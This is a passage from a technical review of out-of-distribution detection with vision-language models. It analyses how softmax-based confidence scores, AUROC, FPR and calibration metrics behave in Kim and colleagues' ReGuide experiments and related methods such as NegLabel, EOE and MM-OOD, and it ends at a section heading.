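$$S = \frac{e^{m/\tau}}{e^{n/\tau} + \sum_i e^{s_i/\tau}}$$

where the temperature $\tau$ sets how much a difference in stated confidence counts. The lower the temperature, the more softmax exaggerates the differences.

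GPT-4o's reply to the centipede image shows what this does. The model gave 40 to "centipede", 45 to "snail", 80 to *none of these classes* and 0 to the other 198 classes. With a temperature of 1, the score is

$$S = \frac{e^{45}}{e^{40} + e^{45} + e^{80} + 198} \approx e^{-35} \approx 6 \times 10^{-16}$$

The reply was uncertain and gave real support to two listed classes, but it got the same score as a fully confident rejection. Simply dividing each number by their total of 165 would have given "snail" a share of 27%.

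Softmax suits raw scores on a scale where one point is a big difference. One point is a small difference on a scale from 0 to 100, but at a temperature of 1, softmax still multiplies the ratio between two options' shares by $e$, or about 2.7, for each point between them. Confidences of 51 and 50 become shares of 73% and 27%, and a five-point lead gives the leading option 99.3%. The score falls between 1% and 99% only if the leading option and its closest rival are within about five points of each other. Kim and colleagues illustrate their prompt with a sample reply that gives 73.07 to "car" and 54.94 to "cat". That reply shows considerable doubt, but its score would still be above 99.99999%.

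The temperature $\tau$ matters a great deal here, but Kim and colleagues don't give its value with their formula or in their conference slides. The table shows the score, in percent, for four replies at different temperatures. The second reply is invented.

| Reply (all other options at 0) | τ = 1 | τ = 5 | τ = 10 | τ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for a listed class | 100 | 100 | 99.1 | 42.6 |
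| 55 for a listed class, 45 for *none* | 99.995 | 87.8 | 45.8 | 7.0 |
| 45 for "snail", 40 for "centipede", 80 for *none* | about 0 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| 100 for *none* | about 0 | about 0 | 0.005 | 0.3 |

At a temperature of 10, the centipede reply scores 2.7%, which is low but hundreds of times higher than the score for a firm rejection. At 20, even the firmest possible acceptance scores only 43%, because the 200 options with a confidence of 0 have so much combined weight. Kim and colleagues report many scores of 100, so their temperature must have been below about 10. It was most likely 1, which is softmax without any rescaling.

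### How much of the clustering comes from the models?

At a temperature of 1, the scores would cluster at 0 and 100 even if the models stated finely graded confidences. The clustering is therefore weak evidence about what the models wrote, and the replies themselves are better evidence.

Kim and colleagues print four replies each from GPT-4o and InternVL2-26B, with the scores before the softmax. In every reply, InternVL2-26B gave one option between 99 and 100 and all the others 0. These included replies for a tree frog, which it got right, and a bucket, which it rejected although "bucket" was on the list. GPT-4o's scores were more varied. Besides the centipede reply, one example is a green bird that it took for a lorikeet, while also giving 8.65 to "toucan", 5.67 to "goldfinch" and smaller amounts to several other classes.

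These eight replies are only illustrations, and they come from a version of the prompt that also asked for reasons. They fit Kim and colleagues' explanation for the InternVL2 models, but GPT-4o did state graded scores, and the softmax seems to have removed those gradations.

Losing those gradations does not always affect detection, because AUROC and FPR depend only on the order of the scores. A weak rejection with a score of $e^{-35}$ still ranks above a strong one with $e^{-100}$, as long as the computer keeps both numbers. Near 1, however, rounding can erase the order. Standard computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so at a temperature of 1, any lead of more than about 37 points gives a score of exactly 1. GPT-4o gave 98.75 to "bald eagle", a listed class, for a photograph of one, and 94.72 to "lorikeet" for the green bird, which belonged to no listed class. The stated numbers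 rank the two images correctly, but their softmax scores tie, and AUROC counts the pair as half right. A temperature of 10 would restore the correct order, with scores of about 99.0% and 98.5%.

One pair of images is not enough to tell how often this happens. Kim and colleagues compared three ways of computing the score, using InternVL2-26B and the prompt described in the next section. The first was the largest ID share, as above. The second subtracted the total share of the outside classes from the total share of the ID classes, and the third subtracted the largest outside share from the largest ID share. The pooled AUROCs were 93.19%, 93.19% and 93.26%, respectively. Kim and colleagues attribute the similarity to the model's habit of giving high confidence to a single class. But all three scores start from the same softmax, which would make them similar even if the model stated more intermediate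 values.

A better test would be to score the stated numbers directly, or at several temperatures. Kim and colleagues have released the models' replies, so anyone could do this without rerunning the models.

### What AUROC measures when there are only two scores

Suppose that every score is either 0 or 100. Let $a$ be the share of ID images that score 100, which the model accepts, and $r$ the share of OOD images that score 0, which it rejects. Draw one ID image and one OOD image at random. The ID image scores higher if the model accepts it and rejects the other, which has probability $ar$. The two tie if the model accepts both or rejects both, and a tie counts as half. So

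$$\text{AUROC} = ar + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[a(1-r) + (1-a)r\bigr] = \frac{a + r}{2}$$

If every score is 0 or 100, AUROC is the average of the ID acceptance rate and the OOD rejection rate. A model that accepts everything or rejects everything gets 50%. An AUROC of 75% could come from a model that accepts 95% of ID images and rejects 55% of OOD images, or from one with the two rates reversed. The first would wrongly accept 45% of OOD images, and the second would wrongly reject 45% of ID images.

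The clustering also leaves the operator with no useful threshold to adjust. With graded scores, an operator can accept fewer ID images in order to catch more OOD ones, but if a model states only 0 or 100, every threshold between them produces the same decisions. On the 5% sample, InternVL2-76B's FPR was 44.46% whether Kim and colleagues set the threshold to accept 90% or 95% of ID images, and InternVL2-26B's was 73.12% in both cases. For GPT-4o, accepting 90% instead of 95% reduced the FPR from 19.3% to 15.6%.

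### Why the false positive rate jumps to 100%

If at least 95% of the ID images score 100, the threshold for the FPR at 95% TPR can stay above 0, and the FPR is the share of OOD images that the model failed to reject, $1 - r$. If more than 5% of the ID images score 0, the threshold must drop to 0 to accept 95% of the ID images. Every OOD image then passes too, so the FPR is 100% however many OOD images the model rejected.

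Kim and colleagues do not make this calculation, but it can be checked against their results for InternVL2-76B. On the 5% sample, the FPR of 44.46% implies that the model rejected 55.54% of the OOD images, exactly the share for which it answered *none of these classes*. With an AUROC of 75.30%, the formula then gives an ID acceptance rate of 2 × 75.30 − 55.54, or about 95.1%, just above the 95% that the measure requires.

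A rate of 95.1% on the 385 ID images with valid answers means that the model accepted 366, the minimum needed to reach 95%. If it had rejected one more, its AUROC would have fallen by 0.13 points, but its FPR would have risen from 44% to 100%.

This happened on the 25% sample. The AUROC was 74.14%, only about a point lower, but the FPR was 100%, so the ID acceptance rate must have been below 95%. On the 5,707 images from that sample for which every compared model gave a valid answer, the FPR was back down to 50.44%, with an AUROC of 73.00%. These two figures imply an acceptance rate of 96.4%. The FPR halved even though the model was slightly worse at separating the images.

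The iNaturalist photographs show how misleading an FPR of 100% can be. InternVL2-76B's AUROC on them was 95.57% on the 25% sample. Because it accepted fewer than 95% of ID images, it must have rejected more than 96% of the iNaturalist photographs, yet its published FPR is 100%, compared with 2% for GPT-4o. Judged by FPR alone, GPT-4o looks excellent and InternVL2-76B useless, although both rejected nearly all of the photographs.

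The exact 100% also helps explain where the clustering comes from. To reach 95%, the threshold had to drop only far enough to accept some of the rejected ID images. If InternVL2-76B had scored some rejected images lower than others, the lowest-scoring OOD images would have stayed below that threshold. Instead, every OOD image passed, so the lowest scores must all have been tied. Softmax alone does not create such ties, so unless the scoring code rounded tiny numbers to zero, the model must have written practically the same numbers for every rejection. For this model, then, Kim and colleagues' explanation looks right, at least for the zeros.

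### Do GPT-4o's intermediate scores help?

Kim and colleagues report that GPT-4o gave some scores between 0 and 100, while InternVL2-76B gave almost none. Their results can also be used to estimate how much those intermediate scores contribute to detection.

On the 5% sample, GPT-4o chose a listed class for 16.1% of the OOD images with valid answers. It did so for at least 90.6% of the ID images, because that was its accuracy, but for less than 95% of them, because a threshold that accepts 95% of the ID images also accepts 19.3% of the OOD ones, which is more than 16.1%. Without confidence scores, its choice of class alone would therefore have given an AUROC between 87.3% and 89.5%. Its actual AUROC was 89.9%, so the intermediate scores added at most about 2.6 points.

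That is a small benefit from 201 numbers per image. An operator who only needs accept-or-reject decisions could probably ask for the class name alone and get a much shorter reply. This would need testing first, because a model may choose differently when it doesn't have to write a number for every class. The estimate applies only to scores after the softmax, and the stated numbers before it might separate the images better.

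### How a model that is nearly always wrong can look calibrated

Kim and colleagues also measured calibration on the ID images alone. The table gives accuracy, ECE and AURC in percent for the 25% sample of ImageNet200, sorted by ECE.

| Model | ID accuracy | ECE | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 87.41 | 2.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 89.78 | 2.42 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.84 | 3.09 | 3.1 |
| GLM-4v | 69.41 | 3.24 | 8.8 |
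| LLaVA-v1.6 | 2.45 | 4.40 | 88.8 |
| InternVL2-76B | 88.30 | 5.52 | 7.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.06 | 7.20 | 7.8 |
| InternVL2-26B | 90.22 | 9.01 | 9.3 |
| InternVL2-4B | 63.46 | 22.48 | 28.3 |

GPT-4o has the lowest ECE and the lowest AURC of the LVLMs. Strangely, LLaVA-v1.6 has a lower ECE than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and all three InternVL2 models, even though it was wrong about 97.55% of the images.

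The figures make sense if the confidence used for the ECE is the OOD score, which is the model's confidence in the best *listed* class. When LLaVA-v1.6 rejects an ID image, it gives no listed class any real confidence, so the score is 0. Its answer is wrong, so the accuracy is also 0, and the mistake adds nothing to the ECE. With two-valued scores, only images that the model accepts but misnames add to the ECE, since they have a confidence of 100 and an accuracy of 0. The ECE is therefore the share of ID images that the model accepts but misnames, and adding it to the accuracy gives the ID acceptance rate.

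For InternVL2-76B, the sum of accuracy and ECE matches the acceptance rates calculated earlier from AUROC and FPR. The sum is 89.09 + 5.97 = 95.06% on the 5% sample and 90.02 + 6.42 = 96.44% on the images that all models answered.

For LLaVA-v1.6, the sum is 6.85%. The model accepted about 7% of the ID images and rejected the other 93%. It correctly named roughly a third of the images it accepted. The rejections make up nearly all of its mistakes, and they all count as well calibrated in the ECE.

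A user would judge calibration by the confidence the model states in the answer it gives. When shown the junco, LLaVA-v1.6 answered *none of these classes* and stated a confidence of 100. If it stated 100 for all its answers, the ECE measured this way would be about 97.5%, not 4.4%.

The same calculation gives ID acceptance rates of 93.8% for InternVL2-76B and 72.7% for GLM-4v on the 25% sample. Both models and LLaVA-v1.6 have a published FPR of 100%, although InternVL2-76B accepted nearly all the ID images and LLaVA-v1.6 accepted almost none.

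It also explains how GLM-4v could have an ECE of only 0.59% on CIFAR-10 with an accuracy of 35.96%. GLM-4v accepted about 37% of the ID images and classified about 98% of those correctly, so nearly all its mistakes were rejections. Qwen-VL-Chat was also usually wrong on CIFAR-10, with an accuracy of 16.08%, but its ECE was 76.82% because it mostly chose wrong classes from the list with high confidence.

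GPT-4o benefits from this way of counting too, though much less. On the 5% sample it got 9.4% of the ID images wrong, and it rejected more than 5% of them, so more than half of its mistakes were rejections. Its low ECE partly reflects a tendency to reject images it would otherwise misname. That is useful, but it is different from stating accurate confidence in the names it does give. A later section covers whether stated confidence tracks correctness in open questions, where there is no list to reject.

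AURC is less misleading, because a model that is nearly always wrong has a high error rate at every threshold. GPT-4o and InternVL2-76B are similar enough in accuracy for a fair comparison. GPT-4o's AURC is 1.9%, close to the 0.5% that a perfect ranking of its answers would give, while a random ranking would give about 10.2%. InternVL2-76B's is 7.5%, which is closer to random (11.7%) than to perfect (0.7%). Kim and colleagues conclude that InternVL2-76B gives high confidence to images it misclassifies, and the acceptance rate supports this. The model misnamed about 5.5% of the ID images with a confidence of 100, so those mistakes tie with the correct answers that also scored 100.

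Calibrating the open-source models' confidence, the suggested remedy, would not fix detection if it only rescaled the scores. When InternVL2-76B accepted an ID image on the 25% sample, it named the right class 94% of the time. Replacing every score of 100 with 94 would bring its ECE on the ID images close to zero. But the same images would still be tied, so the AUROC would stay at 74.1% and the FPR at 100%. To improve those, the model would have to state different scores for clear and doubtful images, or reject more of the OOD images.

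## Does letting the model suggest its own alternatives improve detection?

Kim and colleagues found that letting the model suggest its own alternatives improved detection for all three models they tried. Their method, Reflexive Guidance (ReGuide), asks the model to suggest class names for an image, then adds those names to the options the model can choose from. ReGuide raised the share of OOD images that InternVL2-26B rejected from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten. The method also has drawbacks. The largest, which the published scores leave out, is that GPT-4o with ReGuide gave no usable answer for over a fifth of the ID images.

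### Guessing the names of outside classes

The idea comes from work on CLIP-type models, which can compare an image only with the names someone gives them. *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested CLIP with a list of bird species as the ID classes and photographs of places as the OOD images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the birds, CLIP also accepted 6.66% of the places. Adding the true names of the place categories to the list reduced that to 0.29%. An operator doesn't know in advance what users will upload, so in practice someone has to guess the extra names.

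NegLabel, which did best on far-OOD images in Noda and colleagues' comparison, takes its guesses from a dictionary. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, start from WordNet, a large database of English words. They rank its nouns and adjectives by similarity to the ID names and keep 10,000 of the least similar as *negative labels*. If $s_i$ is the image's similarity to ID name $i$ and $\tilde{s}_j$ its similarity to negative label $j$, the OOD score is

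$$S = \frac{\sum_i e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{s_i/\tau} + \sum_j e^{\tilde{s}_j/\tau}}$$

with $\tau$ = 0.01. An image that resembles many of the negative labels gets a low score. Choosing the labels takes a few minutes and happens only once. After that, Jiang and colleagues report, the extra comparisons usually add less than 1% to CLIP's running time.

Cao and colleagues' method, EOE, has a language model guess OOD class names from the ID names. For near-OOD detection, the model names things that look similar to each ID class but belong to a different group. For far-OOD detection, it first sums up the ID classes in a few broad categories, then names things that resemble those categories but have no direct relation to them. The score is CLIP's highest softmax share for an ID name, minus a quarter of the highest share for a guessed name. In the experiment with birds and places, the guessed names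 lowered the false positive rate to 0.37%, almost as low as the true names did.

Extra names can also match ID images better than the ID class names do. *NegRefine* (Ansari, Wang and Xiong, 2025) shows a photograph of a daisy that a successor to NegLabel rejected, although "daisy" was an ID class. The image's similarity was 0.319 to "daisy" and 0.348 to the negative label "blue-eyed african daisy". With $\tau$ = 0.01, that difference gives the negative label about 18 times the weight of "daisy", so these two labels alone would produce a score of 5%. CLIP tends to give the more specific name the higher similarity. An image of a beach matched "costa rica" better than "beach", and one of a bee on a flower matched "tickseed sunflower" better than "bee".

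Ansari and colleagues use a language model to remove proper nouns and subtypes of ID classes from the negative labels. They also change the score to allow for images that match both an ID class and a negative label. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes as ID, their method's average AUROC over four OOD datasets was 91.8%, compared with 89.3% for NegLabel.

### Two prompts for every image

NegLabel and EOE choose their extra class names before any image arrives and use the same names for every image, whereas ReGuide chooses new names for each image.

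The first prompt includes the image and asks the model for 40 class names. Twenty should be for classes that look similar to the image, and twenty for classes that look dissimilar or belong to a different domain. The prompt also lists the ID classes and tells the model not to suggest them. The suggestions can therefore include the right name for an OOD image, but they should all be wrong for an ID image.

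Kim and colleagues then delete duplicates and any suggestion that exactly matches an ID class. If more than 40 names remain, they keep a sample of 40. This cleaning is fairly crude. One printed list has two spellings of salmon pink. Another, for a hammerhead, includes "great white shark", "starfish" and "snail", which are all ID classes, so either that list was printed before cleaning or the cleaning missed them.

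The second prompt repeats the classification task with the suggestions added, so the model chooses among up to 241 options and states a confidence for each. *None of these classes* stays on the list in case no suggestion fits. The OOD score is still the highest softmax share among the ID classes, but the denominator now includes the suggestions.

For a test image of a donut, the original prompt produced the answer "bagel", which was on the list of ID classes, while "donut" was not. With ReGuide, the suggestions included "chocolate dipped donut", and the model chose that. Kim and colleagues don't report the confidences, but if the model gave 95 to the donut and 60 to "bagel" (invented numbers), the softmax would reduce the score for "bagel" to practically zero, as it did with GPT-4o's centipede. A suggestion therefore only needs a clearly higher confidence than the listed class, even if the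 model still gives that class a fairly high one.

ReGuide also corrected two of GPT-4o's earlier mistakes. GPT-4o labelled the scaly surface "fish scales" instead of "goldfish". For the yellowhammer, it suggested "bunting", "finch", "canary" and other birds, then chose *none of these classes* instead of "goldfinch". These suggestions seem to have helped even though "yellowhammer" wasn't among them.

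However, the model sometimes suggests the correct label but doesn't choose it. For an image labelled "boar", GPT-4o suggested both "boar" and "wild boar" but answered "pig", which was on the list, with a confidence of 95.

### What the 4,170-image test found

Kim and colleagues tested ReGuide on the 5% sample with GPT-4o and the two larger InternVL2 models. They left out LLaVA-v1.6 and GLM-4v because the method relies on good image recognition, so the results don't cover weaker models.

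All figures in the table are percentages. The near and far columns are simple averages of AUROC over the datasets. "Text-only names" is a comparison described below.

| Model and prompt | Valid answers | ID accuracy | Near AUROC | Far AUROC | AUROC, all OOD | FPR at 90% TPR | FPR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-26B | 61.0 | 91.2 | 55.4 | 80.5 | 63.1 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| with text-only names | 69.9 | 89.6 | 57.9 | 82.1 | 65.9 | 62.4 | 62.6 |
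| with ReGuide | 86.1 | 93.5 | 88.5 | 97.6 | 93.2 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| InternVL2-76B | 97.3 | 89.1 | 67.0 | 93.0 | 75.3 | 44.5 | 44.5 |
| with ReGuide | 95.8 | 90.9 | 89.5 | 94.2 | 90.6 | 8.9 | 64.4 |
| GPT-4o | 87.6 | 90.6 | 88.1 | 97.1 | 89.9 | 15.6 | 19.3 |
| with ReGuide | 79.6 | 91.6 | 94.7 | 96.6 | 94.6 | 4.0 | 25.7 |

The gains are largest on near-OOD images, where the original prompt did worst. On far-OOD images, GPT-4o had little room to improve, and its average fell by half a point. InternVL2-26B improved the most. It had been the weakest of the three by a wide margin, but with ReGuide it scored higher than both InternVL2-76B and GPT-4o's original result.

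When the models could suggest their own alternatives, the share of OOD images with valid answers that they placed outside the ID classes rose from 27% to 89% for InternVL2-26B, from 56% to 91% for InternVL2-76B, and from 84% to 96% for GPT-4o. The count behind the 89% must contain an error, because it would leave 618 valid answers for only 400 ID images. The increases are good evidence that the InternVL2 models already had most of the information they needed, but failed to use it when the only alternative to the ID classes was *none of these classes*.

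ReGuide also changed which images got valid answers, but that is unlikely to explain the improvement. When Kim and colleagues looked only at the 1,430 images that every model answered validly, AUROC still rose from 64.6% to 93.2% for InternVL2-26B, from 74.8% to 90.6% for InternVL2-76B and from 88.6% to 93.9% for GPT-4o.

The same check also weakens the claim that ReGuide improves ID accuracy. Kim and colleagues speculate that seeing similar classes side by side helps a model make fine distinctions. They point to a toy poodle that GPT-4o classified correctly after suggesting several poodle crosses, but admit that such examples don't settle the matter. On the shared images, GPT-4o's ID accuracy fell from 93.85% to 92.18%, or from 168 to 165 correct answers out of 179. InternVL2-26B gained five correct answers on the same images. These differences are too small to show whether ReGuide helps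 or hurts ID accuracy.

### Do the names have to come from the image?

To find out whether the image matters, Kim and colleagues tried a version based on EOE. They gave GPT-4o the 200 ID names without any image, asked for 20 similar and 20 dissimilar names, and offered the same 40 to InternVL2-26B for every picture. Its AUROC rose only from 63.1% to 65.9%. The added names included "lynx", "swordfish", "bulldozer" and "typewriter", and adding them led the model to mistake an ID image of a hammerhead for a swordfish.

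This supports choosing names from the image when there is room for only 40. But it is a weak test of the older methods, because they use far more names. NegLabel's default is 10,000, and a rerun of EOE in *Vision Also You Need* used 4 to 12 per ID class, which would be 800 to 2,400 names for this list. An LVLM that must state a confidence for every option can't handle that many. ReGuide's practical advantage may be that a short list is enough when the model sees the image before suggesting names.

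Half of that short list probably helps very little, because GPT-4o's "dissimilar" suggestions hardly depended on the image. The printed lists for a whippet, a yellowhammer, a scaly surface and a boar contain nearly the same objects, including an umbrella, wristwatch, bicycle, electric fan, soccer cleat, refrigerator and telescope. The repetition may come from the first prompt, which contains a single sample answer. Kim and colleagues had already noticed that models tend to copy a lone example.

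InternVL2-26B's "dissimilar" suggestions had the opposite fault. For the hammerhead, the model suggested oysters, krill, cuttlefish and other sea animals, and for a softball picture, it suggested catchers, coaches and baseball gloves.

Kim and colleagues don't report a test using only the similar names, which would show whether an operator could drop the other half. They also don't compare ReGuide with the simpler approach of checking a free description against the list. If naming the object accounts for most of the gain, an operator could do without the 241 confidence numbers.

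### The ID images that ReGuide loses

The FPR at 95% TPR rose for the two stronger models, from 44.5% to 64.4% for InternVL2-76B and from 19.3% to 25.7% for GPT-4o. At 90% TPR, it fell sharply for both. Kim and colleagues attribute the worse results at 95% TPR to a small number of ID images with ambiguous or inaccurate labels, for which the model suggests a better name than the official one. They conclude that the increase is not a negative effect of ReGuide.

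Some of the examples are convincing. GPT-4o called an image labelled "chimpanzee" a monkey figurine, and the picture does seem to show a toy. Another image is labelled "bee", but a plant that looks like a cactus fills most of the frame. An image labelled "canoe" was called "kayaking gear", with a confidence of 100.

The previous section's formula for scores of 0 and 100 puts InternVL2-76B's ID acceptance at about 90% with ReGuide, compared with about 95% without it. The 90% figure is approximate because ReGuide produced some scores in between. The published counts give a firmer limit. The model rejected 19 ID images with the original prompt and at most 34 with ReGuide, since it named 341 of 375 correctly. At most 15 more rejections were therefore enough to raise the FPR by 20 points, because they pushed ID acceptance below 95%.

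GPT-4o may not have lost any ID images in this way. By the same reasoning as in the previous section, it accepted between 90% and 95% of the ID images it answered, both with and without ReGuide. ReGuide changed the scores of the images that GPT-4o rejected. Kim and colleagues report that it pushed more of GPT-4o's scores to 0. As a result, a threshold low enough to accept 95% of the ID images now accepts many more OOD images. Raising ID acceptance from 90% to 95% increased the FPR by about 22 points with ReGuide and about 4 points without it.

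Bad labels are therefore at best an incomplete explanation. Kim and colleagues cite the improvement at 90% TPR as support, but that shows only that the models rejected fewer than a tenth of the ID images, not why they rejected them. Someone could settle the question for InternVL2-76B by looking at the ID images it rejected, of which there are at most 34.

The labels were also the same before ReGuide, when InternVL2-76B probably accepted more of these images. An operator who lists "bee" presumably wants the picture with the bee in it, however large the plant. Ansari and colleagues' daisy and bee example shows the same problem in CLIP-based detectors. This suggests that the problem comes from offering names very close to the ID classes, as ReGuide asks the model to do, and is not limited to a few badly labelled pictures. Removing subtypes and parts of listed classes from the suggestions, as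 *NegRefine* does for subtypes, might recover some of the lost images.

Whether ReGuide is worth using depends on the share of uploads that are OOD. These estimates use InternVL2-76B's own choices, without any threshold, and assume the worst case of 34 lost images. If 200 of 1,000 uploads were OOD, ReGuide would catch about 71 more OOD images and wrongly reject about 33 more in-distribution images. If only 20 of the 1,000 were OOD, it would catch about 7 more and wrongly reject about 40 more.

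### GPT-4o stopped answering

With ReGuide, GPT-4o's share of valid answers fell from 87.6% to 79.6%, and it fell more sharply for ID images. Subtracting the valid OOD answers from the total leaves 374 valid answers for the 400 ID images without ReGuide and about 310 with it. GPT-4o gave a valid and correct answer for 85% of the 400 ID images with the original prompt and for about 71% with ReGuide. The published ID accuracy rose over the same comparison because it counts only valid answers.

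Without ReGuide, a failure to answer was at least weak evidence that the image was OOD. With ReGuide, GPT-4o failed about equally often on OOD and ID images (20% and 22%), so a failure carried almost no information. If every invalid answer counts as a rejection, which is the harshest way to count, the published counts imply that ReGuide lowered GPT-4o's AUROC from 86–88% to 76–85%, depending on how one handles ties. An operator could repeat a failed request or fall back on the original prompt, but either would add to the cost.

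Kim and colleagues don't explain these failures, and the prompt may be one cause. They say the second-stage prompt differs from the original only in the added classes, but the version they print has one sample answer instead of two. In their earlier tests on InternVL2-76B, adding the second sample removed most of the remaining invalid answers. If they ran the prompt as printed, the missing sample may have contributed to the failures, and the comparison is less controlled than they describe. The missing sample can't be the only cause, because InternVL2-76B lost few valid answers and InternVL2-26B gained many.

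### Compute and money

ReGuide uses two prompts, but the first is short, and Kim and colleagues estimate that the method needs only 1.14 times the computation of the original prompt on InternVL2-76B. They multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens and assume that the system processes the image only once. This implies about 1,050 extra tokens per image, including 917 for the first prompt. The remaining 130 or so seem too few for the 40 suggested names and 40 extra confidences, unless the second prompt is shorter than the original. The printed second prompt, which has a single sample answer, would be shorter.

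The actual API cost reported for testing GPT-4o was $107 with ReGuide, which sends each image twice, and $73 without it. That is 1.47 times as much, or about 2.6 cents per image instead of 1.8. The second request also can't start until the first has finished, so users would wait longer.

Kim and colleagues suggest merging the two stages into one prompt to save money. They also note that if the object that matters takes up a small part of the picture, the model may suggest names for the background. This would be hard to fix by changing the prompt.

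### Showing the model other pictures

*Vision Also You Need* (2026) introduces MM-OOD, a detector that chooses the extra names in advance, as EOE does, and passes them to CLIP, so it involves no stated confidence. For near-OOD detection, it shows an LVLM, LLaVA-1.5, the most typical photograph of each ID class with the class name, and the LVLM suggests things that look similar. On two small sets of related ImageNet classes, MM-OOD had an FPR of 4.5% at 95% TPR, compared with 6.7% for EOE.

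The same approach did worse than expected on far-OOD images. *Vision Also You Need* attributes this to the photographs, which kept the suggestions too close to the ID classes. For far-OOD images, MM-OOD therefore has the model first name something unrelated to the ID classes. An image generator draws it, and the model suggests further names from the drawing.

Letting the model suggest its own alternatives brought only small gains, in tests that left little room for improvement. Averaged over four ID datasets, the FPR at 95% TPR was 1.43% with the model's suggestions, compared with 1.65% for EOE and 1.59% for MaxLogit, which uses no extra names. On the bird dataset, the model's suggestions gave an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 98.6% for random WordNet words.

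The test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes is harder, but the detector still lowered the FPR by less than a point on average. Some of the OOD images in that test may actually be in-distribution. Ansari and colleagues cite a manual check in which 59.5% of the sampled images from Places, one of the four OOD datasets, belonged to an ImageNet class.

The trouble with far-OOD images probably matters less for ReGuide. MM-OOD shows the model pictures of ID classes, so the suggestions have to cover whatever users upload later. ReGuide shows it the upload itself, so the method needs a name close to that picture, even if the picture is nothing like the ID classes. InternVL2-26B's results fit this. Its "dissimilar" names stayed close to the image, but its AUROC on far-OOD images still rose from 80.5% to 97.6%. For a picture of a dotted surface, it chose "polka dot", one of its *similar* suggestions.

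*Vision Also You Need* does not compare MM-OOD with ReGuide. *NegAS* (2026), which extends negative labels to detectors that locate objects in a picture, also has a language model propose the labels from the ID categories alone. A brief search found no independent test of ReGuide, though one may exist. Without one, the evidence for ReGuide comes from its designers' own experiment, which used three models from 2024 and 400 ID images.

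## What happens with unusual images and with questions that have no right answer?

All the tests so far gave the model a list of classes and asked it to sort images into them. Most people ask an LVLM ordinary questions instead. If the image is unusual, the model may miss an answer that is visible in it. It can also make the opposite mistake and answer a question that has no right answer.

Research on unusual images goes back to at least 2023, when Han and colleagues studied how GPT-4V, the predecessor of GPT-4o, performed under distribution shifts. Lin and colleagues tested ten newer models.

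### Objects that are easy to overlook

Lin and colleagues started from four collections of photographs with labelled objects. COCO and LVIS show everyday scenes, and nuScenes and Cityscapes show streets as seen from a car. Two scoring models, CLIP and BLIP-2, then rated how well each object's name fitted its photograph. A scoring model flagged an object if its rating fell below 0.05 or if another category scored higher. An ordinary car can therefore count as out-of-distribution (OOD) because the person in front of it scores higher. Flagged objects can also be strange in themselves, like a skateboard made of cake.

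Objects that both models flagged form the hard split, OOD-H, and objects that only one flagged form the simple split, OOD-S. For each object, the tested model had to say whether the image contains it and, separately, whether the image does *not* contain it. The right answer is "yes" to one question and "no" to the other, so a model that always says "yes" scores 50%.

The table gives accuracy in percent over all four collections. The last three columns show results on the same questions when the models were also asked to reason step by step.

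| Model | ID | OOD-S | OOD-H | ID, step by step | OOD-S, step by step | OOD-H, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 73.4 | 65.1 | 78.1 | 62.4 | about 64 |
| Gemini | 91.1 | 71.8 | 63.5 | 94.4 | 69.4 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4 | 68.9 | 68.7 | 93.3 | 68.3 | 68.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.7 | 73.0 | 66.8 | 90.7 | 71.6 | 65.2 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.7 | 68.7 | 66.3 | 74.5 | 59.8 | 61.1 |
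| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.8 | 64.5 | 63.2 | 65.0 | 59.7 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 89.1 | 64.4 | 61.1 | 85.1 | 63.2 | 57.4 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 84.8 | 63.0 | 60.7 | 83.0 | 59.8 | 56.0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 90.9 | 69.6 | 59.1 | 93.2 | 66.9 | 69.3 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7 | 72.4 | 58.5 | 90.5 | 69.9 | 67.1 |

(For Qwen2.5-VL on OOD-S, Lin and colleagues print 64.7, but their results for the four collections average to 68.9, so the table uses that figure.)

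With the plain questions, every model lost between 22 and 33 points from ID to OOD-H. Being larger or more expensive did not help much. Qwen2.5-VL, with 7 billion parameters, did better on OOD-H than GPT-4o, and the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL beat the 7-billion-parameter version on OOD-H in three of the four collections. The newest model tested, Qwen2.5-VL, is from 2025, so these results don't directly cover the models of 2026.

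The averages hide large differences between the collections. These are GPT-4o's results with the plain questions:

| Collection | ID | OOD-S | OOD-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 93.3 | 76.7 | 70.5 |
| LVIS | 93.1 | 58.3 | 41.7 |
| nuScenes | 86.7 | 74.9 | 58.9 |
| Cityscapes | 96.5 | 89.3 | 81.3 |

The fall from 87% to 59% therefore applies only to nuScenes. GPT-4o still got 81% right on the hard split of Cityscapes, which also shows streets.

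Guessing, which would score 50%, is the wrong baseline for GPT-4o's 41.7% on LVIS. According to the labels, every object asked about in the OOD splits is in the picture, so a model that saw none of them and consistently said they were absent would get both questions wrong each time and score 0%. GPT-4o's result means that it said the LVIS objects were absent more often than it found them. LVIS labels are very fine-grained, so some of these answers may be disagreements about what to call an object.

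Under this design, a model that claimed to see every object it was asked about would score 100%, because the OOD splits test only for missed objects. That suits a driving system that must not miss a pedestrian, but it tells us little about whether a model can say "no" when an object is absent.

The comparison may also be flawed. Lin and colleagues describe the ID pairs as random pairings of images and categories, excluding the flagged pairs. If some of these images don't contain the category they are paired with, part of the gap isn't due to unusual images, because noticing that a street has no giraffe is easier than finding a half-hidden fork.

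Harder questions lowered accuracy on ordinary images too. In a separate test with questions of increasing difficulty, GPT-4o's accuracy at recognising that an object was present fell from 95% on ID images to 76% on OOD-H. Its accuracy at counting the objects fell from 48% to 36%. On questions that required it to count correctly and also compare the numbers of two kinds of object, its accuracy fell from 31% to 24%. Lin and colleagues say the shift does the most damage in the last task, but by their own figures GPT-4o, which was already bad at counting on ID images, lost the fewest points there.

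### Out-of-distribution, or only difficult?

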